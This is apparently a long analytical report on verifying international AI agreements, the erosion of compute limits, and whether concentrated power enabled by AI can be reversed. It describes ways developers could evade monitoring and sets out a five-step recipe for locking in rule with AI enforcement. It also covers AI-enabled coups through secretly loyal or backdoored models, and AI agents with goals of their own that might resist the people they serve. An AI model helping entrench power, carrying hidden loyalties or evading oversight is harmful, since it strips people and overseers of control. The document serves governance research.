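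Synthetic DNA is much harder to control. A virus copies itself once somebody has made it, so one small order may be enough. Many suppliers check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, but buyers can split an order among several companies or buy a machine to make the DNA themselves. In 2018 Canadian researchers described how they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from fragments they bought by mail for about $100,000. The work took rare skill, but if AI makes that skill unnecessary, inspectors may have to look inside ordinary laboratories.

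Advanced chips are easier to watch than a developer's other inputs. Baker and colleagues point out that electricity has many innocent uses, and that data and algorithms take up little space. But an agreement that relies on chips will weaken as each project needs fewer of them.

### Ways to check on AI developers

Inspectors have to check that the computing a developer declares follows the rules, and that nobody is hiding other computing. A cheat will look for the weakest check, so excellent monitoring of declared training helps little if someone can hide a data center. The table is based on Baker and colleagues' assessment of the main methods.

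| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips that disappear after leaving the factory | What registered chips are doing | Practical for new chips, harder for those already sold |
| Data-center inspection | Missing chips, hidden rooms, tampering | Sites that nobody suspects | Nuclear inspectors already use similar methods |
| Satellite images | Large buildings and their heat | Underwater or disguised sites, and what the chips are doing | Available now, as a supplement |
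| Power sensors in data centers | More computing than the developer declared | Small secret projects | Needs new equipment and research |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Encrypted traffic, unless inspectors have the key | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Checks built into chips | Which program, model and data a chip used | Activity on hacked chips or chips without the feature | Early versions exist but are probably hackable |
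| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that enough employees know about | Small, loyal teams | Could start soonest |
| National intelligence | Violations by governments that refuse to cooperate | Well-guarded secrets | In use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Power sensors are most useful when inspectors can also check the work a developer declares. Suppose a developer declares that a data center spent a month training one model, and gives inspectors the code, the data and copies of the model saved along the way. The inspectors rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of training, on computers that both sides trust, to see whether each leads from one saved copy to the next. They use the power readings to estimate how much computing the site did in total. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of it, little was left for a secret project.

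At this scale, even small errors leave room for cheating. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. If a register accounted for 99% of 2 million chips, 20,000 would be missing. At the speed assumed earlier for MIRI's draft treaty, those chips would need about two months to perform 10^26 operations, a hundred times the draft's limit.

Whistleblowing requires no new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. The arithmetic is the same as in the unilateralist's curse, but here one person acting alone helps. A government could respond by using only 20 carefully vetted people, which would cut the chance to 18%. Small teams also become more practical as AI does more of the research.

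The methods can reinforce one another. A government that built an underwater data center to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and an employee might reveal it. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have six largely independent ways to verify compliance. But they expect that cheats could get around the methods that rely on chips and sensors until engineers have developed and tested those methods much further. Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify.

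### How limits on computing wear out

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing that a given capability requires. They combined scores from many tests into a single scale. By comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way, they found that multiplying the computing by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points. The best models also gained 0.297 points a year that extra computing did not explain. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

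e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

At a sixfold reduction each year, the computing needed for the same task falls by a factor of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 in three years. MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations and leaves those below 10^22 unmonitored. The computing needed would fall by a factor of 100, the ratio between these two limits, in ln 100 / ln 6, or about 2.6 years. An unmonitored run could then produce a model as capable as one that needed 10^24 operations when the treaty began.

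The true rate of improvement is very uncertain. One family of models implies fourfold a year, another implies twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

| Yearly improvement | Where the figure comes from | Reduction after three years | Time to close a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | An earlier study | 27 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues' main estimate | 216 times | 2.6 years |
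| 9 times | Their estimate for the models with the most efficient algorithms | 729 times | 2.1 years |
| 50 times | The top of their range | 125,000 times | 1.2 years |

Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 30% more computing each year, and concludes that monitoring must either keep expanding or cover a lot of computing from the start.

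A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 13,000 H100s for three months, in a data center that satellites could probably find. After three years at the sixfold rate, about 60 chips would be enough, and they would fit in one room. Barnett and Scher argue that governments can probably see one another's AI projects by spying while those projects need thousands of chips, but that this could change.

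MIRI's draft lets people own up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The allowance would have to shrink sixfold a year to keep those owners from training more capable models over time, and it would fall below one chip after about 19 months. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual computers as well as data centers.

Recent models give further reason to doubt limits based on training operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set performance records. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 since June. At the sixfold rate,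 that tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on checking computing. Another user replied that it covered most Claude models, not all of them, so the strongest might have needed more. The most dangerous abilities might also still require very large runs.

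OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to do particular tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that this leaves out the later training. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. Anthropic would instead test finished models and track how much AI research is done by AI. Those measures are closer to the danger, but inspectors would need to see much more than a count of chips.

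The sixfold rate may overstate how fast small, hidden projects improve. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help large training runs but do little for small ones. If small runs improved only twofold a year, the hundredfold gap would last 6.6 years, which is still far too short for a long reflection. Baker and colleagues doubt that any limit can hold indefinitely, and suggest using verification to understand the newest capabilities and build defenses before those capabilities spread.

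### Watching the research

The usual answer to this erosion is to restrict the research that makes training cheaper. MIRI's draft restricts both that research and research that could undermine its verification. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, and expect governments to draw on their experience with nuclear and chemical weapons research.

Controlling ideas is difficult even in those fields. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about hydrogen bomb design. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. Machine learning has many more researchers, and the same methods are useful in medicine, translation and AI safety.

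To enforce a ban on ideas, inspectors might have to read unpublished drafts and question researchers about their work. Suppose they screen 100,000 people, ten of whom are secretly doing forbidden research, with a method that is right 99% of the time. They would flag about 1,000 innocent people along with the ten. Other researchers would avoid topics close to the banned ones, including some that could make AI safer. Although the ban is meant to give people time to think, critics would find it hard to show that it was unnecessary if the evidence they needed came from forbidden research.

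A less intrusive option is to limit the computing available for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

If research labor stayed the same, a 90% cut in research computing would reduce the pace to 0.1^0.45, or about 35% of what it was. The hundredfold gap would take about seven years to close instead of 2.6. But AI can supply research labor, and 6.6 times as much labor would cancel out the cut.

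Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to enforce such a limit on companies. Each company would log every computing job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. They estimate that capping research on more capable AI at 15% of computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think determined companies could defeat the basic version, for instance by using outside computers or mislabeling their research. They believe stronger audits could keep the error around 6%.

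Someone would also have to decide which research counts as capabilities work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather include too much than too little, but they treat work that needs little computing as negligible. Under such a rule, researchers could think, write and run small experiments without supervision. The rule would threaten free inquiry much less than a ban on ideas, and it should work as long as the important discoveries require large experiments.

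### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Inspections can expose military and commercial secrets, so governments have a reason to refuse them. Structured transparency reduces this problem by giving inspectors the answer to an agreed question and as little else as possible. Similarly, a sniffer dog can signal that a suitcase contains explosives without anyone opening it.

One version for AI uses a feature of some chips called confidential computing. The developer and the inspectors first examine a testing program together. The developer then supplies its encrypted model, and the inspectors supply their test questions. The chip runs the program without showing either side the other's data and releases only a signed result, such as "pass" or "fail". A thousand pass-or-fail results contain at most 1,000 bits, whereas a model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion, so inspectors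 could not copy the model this way. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic.

The method is only as trustworthy as the chip, and a government may suspect that a rival's supplier has built in a hidden weakness. The two sides could instead run the tests on a small group of computers that both have secured. The developer may also worry about what secret test questions reveal, but if it sees them in advance, it can prepare a model to pass.

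Cryptography offers a stronger guarantee. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for checking nuclear warheads. The host loads two sets of detectors with the reverse of the pattern that neutrons would leave after passing through a genuine warhead. The inspector randomly picks one set to place behind a warhead known to be real and places the other behind the warhead being checked. If both warheads are genuine, the patterns cancel out and each set gives the same even reading, which reveals nothing about the design. A host who adjusts one set to match a fake has a 50% chance of being caught in each round, or 97% over five rounds.

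In principle, a developer could prove in a similar way that a model came from the declared code and data. Producing the proof usually takes far more computing than the original calculation, so it is impractical for a large training run. A proof about declared computing also cannot rule out a secret data center, so inspectors would still need registers, satellites and informants. Proving that a developer followed the rules would not show that the rules made anyone safer.

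### Whether rivals are safer inspectors than one body

A single inspection agency could hide a violation by a government it favored or invent one by a government it disliked. Rivals have good reason to expose each other's cheating, so a smaller country might trust the United States and China to watch each other closely. On a smaller scale, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several outside organizations access similar to what the company's own risk-assessment staff have.

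Sharing inspections among several governments makes theft of information more likely but can make unjustified shutdowns less likely. If each of five inspecting governments has an independent 5% chance of stealing what it sees, the chance of a theft is 23%, compared with 5% for a single inspector. But if all five must approve before anyone can switch off a data center, and each has an independent 5% chance of approving an unjustified shutdown, all five will approve it only once in 3.2 million cases. The best arrangement would therefore hide as much information as possible from every inspector and divide the authority to act on the results. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend requiring several parties' approval when a monitoring device can also shut down chips. But any one government could then protect a real violator by withholding approval, as with the vetoes in MIRI's draft.

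Rival governments also can't be relied on to protect each other's citizens. The United States and China would each object if the other stole its models, but might not mind much if the other used employee interviews to find dissidents. They could even agree that each should watch its own researchers more closely. Monitoring by rivals mainly protects governments from one another, so the people being monitored would still need courts and legal limits on what inspectors may collect.

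## Can concentrated power be handed back?

The fact that every past ruler has eventually lost power is weaker evidence than it seems against the dilemma's fifth premise, that concentrated power is hard to reverse. Rulers lost power for particular reasons, many of which would not apply to a world government with advanced AI.

### What has ended concentrated power so far

The economist Bryan Caplan studied twentieth-century totalitarian regimes in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Military defeat ended Nazi Germany after 12 years. The Soviet Union and Maoist China changed course because their leaders died and later successors did not want to continue as before. Khrushchev denounced Stalin, Deng Xiaoping largely returned farming to private hands, and Gorbachev began reforms that he could not control. Caplan denies that economic failure forced these changes,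 because Communist rule was most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

In a post on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or were just unlucky. He leans toward bad luck, since the Soviet leadership could have considered only hard-liners for leader in 1985, and Mao could have had Deng killed. But officials who saw richer and freer countries lost faith in their own system, and regimes that isolated their officials to keep them loyal, as North Korea has, fell behind their rivals in wealth and weapons. A world government would avoid both problems because there would be no rivals and no freer countries for its officials to see.

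People can also protect themselves from a bad government by leaving. About three million left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and when Hungary opened its border in 1989, so many more left that it helped bring down the East German government. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, in an essay for the Cato Institute, argues that people would lose this protection under a world government. He considers this a greater danger than the loss of competition between states, but a lesser one than global despotism. A person who emigrates gets a different government, while a single vote almost never decides an election. Somin accepts that a world government might let people move more freely between its regions, but this would help them escape only bad regional policies, not global ones.

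Revolts have usually succeeded only when the ruler's own forces joined them or stood aside. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days in December 1989, once the army stopped defending him.

Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
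| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

He says these are guesses, but they show how much he relies on rivals. The earlier comparison treated a permanent guardian as being as bad as the harmful step. A guardian was then worth having if its chance of never leaving was below 59%, or below 24% if the actors' errors were correlated. If 25% were the chance of a disastrous guardian, a guardian would be worth having if the errors were independent, but not quite worth having if they were correlated.

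Caplan concluded that unification could be a greater threat than the disasters it was meant to prevent, although he wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost sleep over it. When Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one, Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, and that the danger was what it might become. Somin makes a similar point with a democratic world government that has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. The chance that it becomes one within a century is about 63%. Somin gives the figure as 37%, which is the chance that it avoids dictatorship.

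### How AI could remove these limits

Caplan thought that longer lives would make totalitarian rule more stable, and that Stalin and Mao might still be in power if they had not aged. But *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that ending aging would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer.

Both can be right, because removing one danger matters little while the others remain. Suppose that old age, invasion, a coup and a popular revolt each have a 2% chance of ending a ruler's power in any year. The ruler can then expect to last about 12.5 years. Eliminating old age alone raises that to 16.7 years. Eliminating invasion and coups as well raises it to 50 years, and if AI also cuts the danger of revolt to 1 in 10,000 a year, it rises to 10,000 years.

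Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove nearly all of these dangers together. They and MacAskill, in his essay on persistent path-dependence for Forethought, describe how a dominant government might do it:

1. **Record the goal in an AI.** A written constitution leaves gaps. The founders could instead discuss thousands of hard cases with an AI until it understood what they wanted. Later officials could ask it about situations that the founders never imagined.
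2. **Automate enforcement.** AI police and soldiers would obey the constitution, prevent anyone from building disloyal AI forces, and consult the original AI in unclear cases. The government would no longer depend on people who might join a coup.
3. **Store copies in many places.** Suppose there are ten sites, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction in any year, and the government replaces lost copies every year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10^20. In practice, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.
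4. **Check working AIs against the original.** An AI's goals might change as it learns. The government could often reset its AIs to an earlier, tested state. It could also start several fresh copies of the original, show them the evidence in different orders, and follow the majority. If an argument kept changing the AIs' goals, the government could stop them from hearing it, or even halt research in philosophy.
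5. **Design the successors.** Rulers might live indefinitely, or choose the preferences of the AIs and perhaps the children that come after them. MacAskill points out that such a dictatorship might need little surveillance, because its citizens would sincerely support it.

The fourth step is the least certain. Nobody can yet reliably give an AI a goal or confirm that the AI has kept it. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant government would face an easier version of this problem than today's developers do. It would need only human-level AI, and it could use slow and expensive methods because it could ban any competitor that used faster ones. They admit they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, since a government could achieve that by letting society stagnate. They claim only that such stability is feasible,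 not that anyone will choose it.

Finnveden and colleagues consider whether a government could afford to watch everyone, though doing so might be unnecessary. In 2022, renting enough chips to roughly match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. One AI guard for each person would have cost about $88,000 per person per year, roughly seven times world output per person. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. A guard would cost about $2,400 a year after 20 years at the slowest of these rates, or about $300 a year after ten years at the fastest. Universal surveillance of this kind depends on much cheaper computing or a much richer world, both of which AGI might bring.

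A government would not need all these tools from the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to become secure for the next 20, and then for the next 40. If each period is twice as long as the last and the leaders have a 90% chance of staying in power through each one, they have about a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or 10,230 years. If every period were 10 years long, with the same 90% chance for each, they would have to last 1,023 periods to rule for that long, and their chance of doing so would be practically zero.

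Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to speed up political and technological change so much that even leaders with no grand ambitions would want more stability for their own safety. Once they had paid for the necessary equipment, extending their rule might cost little. The first ten years of a guardian that is supposed to be temporary could therefore determine whether anyone can remove it later.

### Does lock-in need a dominant institution?

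Goldstein and Salib object that this account assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which no government has ever had. They think the main question is how such an institution could arise. Elections, individual rights and the separation of powers exist to prevent such dominance, and they doubt that members of a pluralist society would agree to give them up. People can already make binding deals through contracts and laws of varying strength, so it is unclear why they would want one that AI enforces forever.

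The absence of a world government so far is weak evidence about the future because, as Finnveden and colleagues note, one has been technically possible for only a short time. Ordinary contracts also don't bind great powers, which is why the rivals Fearon describes cannot trust each other's promises. Governments that feared each other might accept permanent enforcement because weaker promises had failed.

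Lock-in might not need a single dominant institution either. MacAskill argues that one country could use AI to lock in its constitution, and that the lock-in could last if the country kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could lock in a treaty the same way. But a country that froze its research to protect its values would fall behind its rivals, as Caplan's isolated regimes did. National lock-in would therefore last only if defense were much easier than attack, or if technology had stopped advancing everywhere.

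Goldstein and Salib also expect AI agents to have goals of their own, which might lead them to bargain with a ruler or resist him. That could restrain a tyrant, but only if the attempt to make the AIs loyal had failed. Those AIs might also defy the people he ruled.

Goldstein and Salib's objection is a good reason to doubt that lock-in will happen by default in a world of competing democracies. It is much less reassuring about a global enforcer, because building one means deliberately creating the kind of dominant institution that has never existed. If they are right that dominance is the crucial step toward lock-in, that is a strong reason not to create such an institution.

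### Seizing power with AI

A dominant institution could also arise without broad agreement, through a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger. Anyone who seizes or keeps power today needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, and any of them may refuse. If AI can do their jobs, a few leaders could manage without them.

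| Risk factor | How it could help a coup | Main safeguards proposed | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems loyal to one leader | A head of state or company replaces staff who might disobey with AI that will not | Build AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and buy military AI from several developers | The leader may control the people who write the rules |
| Secret loyalties | An insider or foreign agent trains a model to serve a hidden master, and it passes the loyalty on to later models | Outside audits, and strong security around training | Auditors may fail to find a well-hidden loyalty |
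| Exclusive access to powerful AI | A small group uses it to plan strategy, hack systems or design weapons before anyone can respond | Share capabilities with several independent groups, and monitor how insiders use them | Wider access also gives more people dangerous abilities |

These safeguards are most useful before one group gets far ahead. A legislature with its own advanced AI might notice a president's AI behaving suspiciously, and armed forces that used systems from several developers would be harder to capture all at once. Goldstein and Salib welcome protections against AI-enabled coups as part of ordinary liberal government.

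A guardian would make the third risk factor worse. To enforce a ban on dangerous AI, it might need better AI than anyone else and the power to stop others from catching up. Its staff could then stage a coup, even if the governments that founded it intended to dissolve it on time.

### The record of temporary powers

Republics have long tried to give someone emergency powers and then take them back. In the early Roman Republic, a consul could name a dictator for a particular task, such as fighting a war. The dictator had to step down when the task was done, or after six months at most. Rome appointed dozens of dictators between about 500 and 202 BC, and as far as the partly legendary records show, they generally obeyed the limit.

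The office then fell out of use for more than a century. Sulla revived it in 82 BC, after winning a civil war, and had himself appointed dictator with no time limit. He killed many opponents, rewrote the constitution, and then resigned. Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC. He was assassinated within weeks, but more civil war followed, and his heir Augustus became Rome's sole ruler.

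Early Roman dictators led citizens who expected to return to their farms, while the other magistrates remained in office. By Sulla's time, soldiers served for years and relied on their general to get them land, so Sulla had an army that would march on Rome for him. The six-month limit on a dictator's term held until generals had personal armies. AI forces loyal to one leader would resemble the armies of Sulla and Caesar. Caesar's death shows that removing a ruler does not necessarily return power to the institutions he took it from.

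Modern evidence also suggests that emergency powers are risky. In their 2021 study *Autocratization by Decree*, Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the yearly chance of erosion were normally 4%, for example, it would rise to 7%, and the five-year chance would rise from 18% to 30%.

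Governments in the study did not declare states of emergency at random. A war or an economic collapse may lead to a state of emergency and also damage democracy directly, and a leader who already wants more power has a reason to declare one. The true effect of emergency powers could therefore be smaller than 75%. But most of these emergencies took place in countries with foreign rivals, open borders and human soldiers, so the figure may understate the danger from a global guardian that had none of these.

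The Patriot Act of 2001 shows what can happen when a power has an end date. Congress set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but later made 14 of them permanent and renewed the other two several times. The National Security Agency used one of those two to collect the phone records of most Americans, which Congress banned in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. The two provisions lapsed in March 2020, more than 18 years after the act passed, because the House and Senate could not agree on another renewal. They remained in force for investigations already under way.

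Congress created another surveillance power, Section 702, in 2008. It lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal widened the range of companies that had to cooperate and set the next end date for April 2026. The program can continue for a time after an end date, because existing court approvals remain valid until they expire.

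### Which safeguards could hold

A **sunset clause** is much weaker if the person who holds the power can also renew it. Under a 1976 law, an American national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. Congress can end an emergency early, but since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, the president has been able to veto its decision. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency Donald Trump had declared on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him.

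If somebody else decides whether to renew a guardian's power, repeated votes can end that power even when each renewal is likely. A guardian that needs a new vote every five years and has a 90% chance of winning each one has about a 12% chance of lasting a century. If it can use its power to raise its chance of winning each vote to 98%, its chance of lasting a century rises to about 67%. A sunset clause can also end a protection too early, as New START's expiry date arguably did.

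**Vetoes** can make a guardian's power easier or harder to end, depending on whether they block its renewal or its termination. Suppose five governments supervise the guardian, and each independently has an 80% chance of wanting it to continue. If it continues only when all five agree, it has a 33% chance of renewal. If it ends only when all five agree, it has a 0.2^5 chance of ending, or about 1 in 3,000. MIRI's draft treaty is closer to the second arrangement, because either council member could prolong the halt. A guardian meant to be temporary should need consent to continue, although this makes it easier for one government to remove a protection that all the others still need.

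**Divided control** makes it harder for one person to keep a guardian's power, but the people who share control may pool their influence to get around the limits on each of them, as Caesar, Pompey and Crassus did around 60 BC. Control can also become less divided over time. Somin observes that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power despite federal constitutions, especially during crises. A guardian would exist because of a crisis, so people would often tell its members that it was the wrong time to limit its power.

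**Independent forces** can remove a guardian that ignores its own rules, which none of the other safeguards can do alone. The American states before 1861 kept their militias partly for this purpose. But a force strong enough to defeat a global guardian could probably also take the steps that the guardian exists to prevent. If the guardian disarms everyone to be sure of preventing those steps, nobody can remove it.

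A safer version would give outsiders control over something the guardian needs, without giving them dangerous weapons. The guardian's own computers could run on the chips Buterin proposes, which stop working unless several international bodies keep authorizing them with digital signatures. If the bodies stopped signing, the guardian would lose its AI. This would work only while the guardian could not make its own chips or seize the signing keys. Since controlling chips is one of the most practical ways to control AI, a guardian might well have taken over the chip factories. The founders would have to forbid this from the beginning, and outsiders would have to keep checking that the guardian complied.

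### Who enforces an expiry date against the enforcer?

When an American president's term ends, soldiers, judges and officials start to obey the next president, although no higher authority removes the old one. They switch partly because each expects the others to, and the fixed date helps because everyone knows when to switch. An outgoing president who wanted to stay would have to persuade thousands of people to break the law together.

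AI forces would make this protection much weaker if they obeyed whoever controlled their training, but they could also make it stronger. Finnveden and colleagues note that an AI institution could resist every kind of change except those its founders had approved, such as the result of a vote, and could stop when its goals required it to. Its AI soldiers could refuse all orders after the expiry date, so the guardian would give up power because of the same kind of AI enforcement that would keep a locked-in dictatorship in place.

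This moves the problem to an earlier stage, because someone has to inspect the AIs before they take charge, make sure that nobody can retrain them, and keep trusted copies where the guardian can't reach them. The rule also has to hold up when people dispute what counts as leaving. A guardian could give up its title but keep the best AI, or let a successor with the same staff replace it. The founders could allow renewal by vote, but the guardian may then try to influence the voters. Forbidding renewal would end the protection even if the danger remains.

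No government can yet verify an AI's goals well enough to rely on this. A coalition that created a guardian in 2026 would give away power before it had a dependable way to get it back. If there is time, the coalition should first develop and test a way to remove the guardian, while the guardian still needs human staff, outside suppliers and the consent of its members.

### How many people should hold power afterward?

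Handing power back also requires deciding how many people should receive it. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses simple models to estimate that the chance of a near-best future is highest with between 10,000 and one million powerholders, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do.

In one model, most powerholders care little about the resources in distant galaxies. A few, whom the article calls "bodhisattvas", would use those resources to do the most good, while "rivals" want them for something incompatible. If B bodhisattvas and R rivals divide the resources equally, the world achieves B / (B + R) of the possible value. If each type makes up one person in 10,000, a small group will probably contain neither, in which case nobody puts the resources to good use. In a large group, the expected share of the possible value approaches one half, and adding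 more people hardly changes it.

Adding "destroyers" changes the result. A single destroyer reduces the value to zero, for instance by starting a wasteful race through space. The table shows the example with one destroyer per 100,000 people.

| Number of powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
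| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.002% |

The decline at the bottom of the last column is another case of the unilateralist's curse, except that the destroyers act on purpose. Forethought gives this model less weight because it thinks a single actor probably could not destroy that much. If an enforcer or good defenses could stop destroyers, spreading power widely would carry little risk.

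Two other models also favor having more powerholders. In the first, people with different goals may all care slightly about the same thing, such as ending suffering on distant worlds. If each person values a unit of spending on this shared goal at m times a unit spent on a private one, a deal to fund it benefits everyone once there are at least 1/m people. If m is 1/10,000, that takes 10,000 people. In the second, powerholders may think better if their equals can argue with them. Forethought expects most of that benefit to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between ten and 100, although it might take up to 10,000 people before somebody champions a rare but important moral idea.

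Forethought stresses that the results depend heavily on guesses. Its estimate of how common bodhisattvas are ranges from one person in four to one in a million. The models assume that one moral view is correct and that its value keeps rising in proportion to resources. They leave out fairness and the likelihood that people who seize power are worse than average. They also treat powerholders as if they were as varied as humanity, although members of a coup would probably resemble one another. For these reasons, Forethought thinks the best number of powerholders is probably higher than the models' results.

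The models are more useful for comparing large differences in how widely power is shared than for choosing an exact number of powerholders. In the table without destroyers, going from one ruler to 10,000 powerholders raises the expected value from almost nothing to 43%, while going from 10,000 to a million adds only seven percentage points. Preventing a takeover by a handful of people therefore matters much more in these models than making an already broad distribution of power broader. A guardian that handed its power to a small committee of its founders would keep its promise to leave, but most of the loss from concentrated power would remain.
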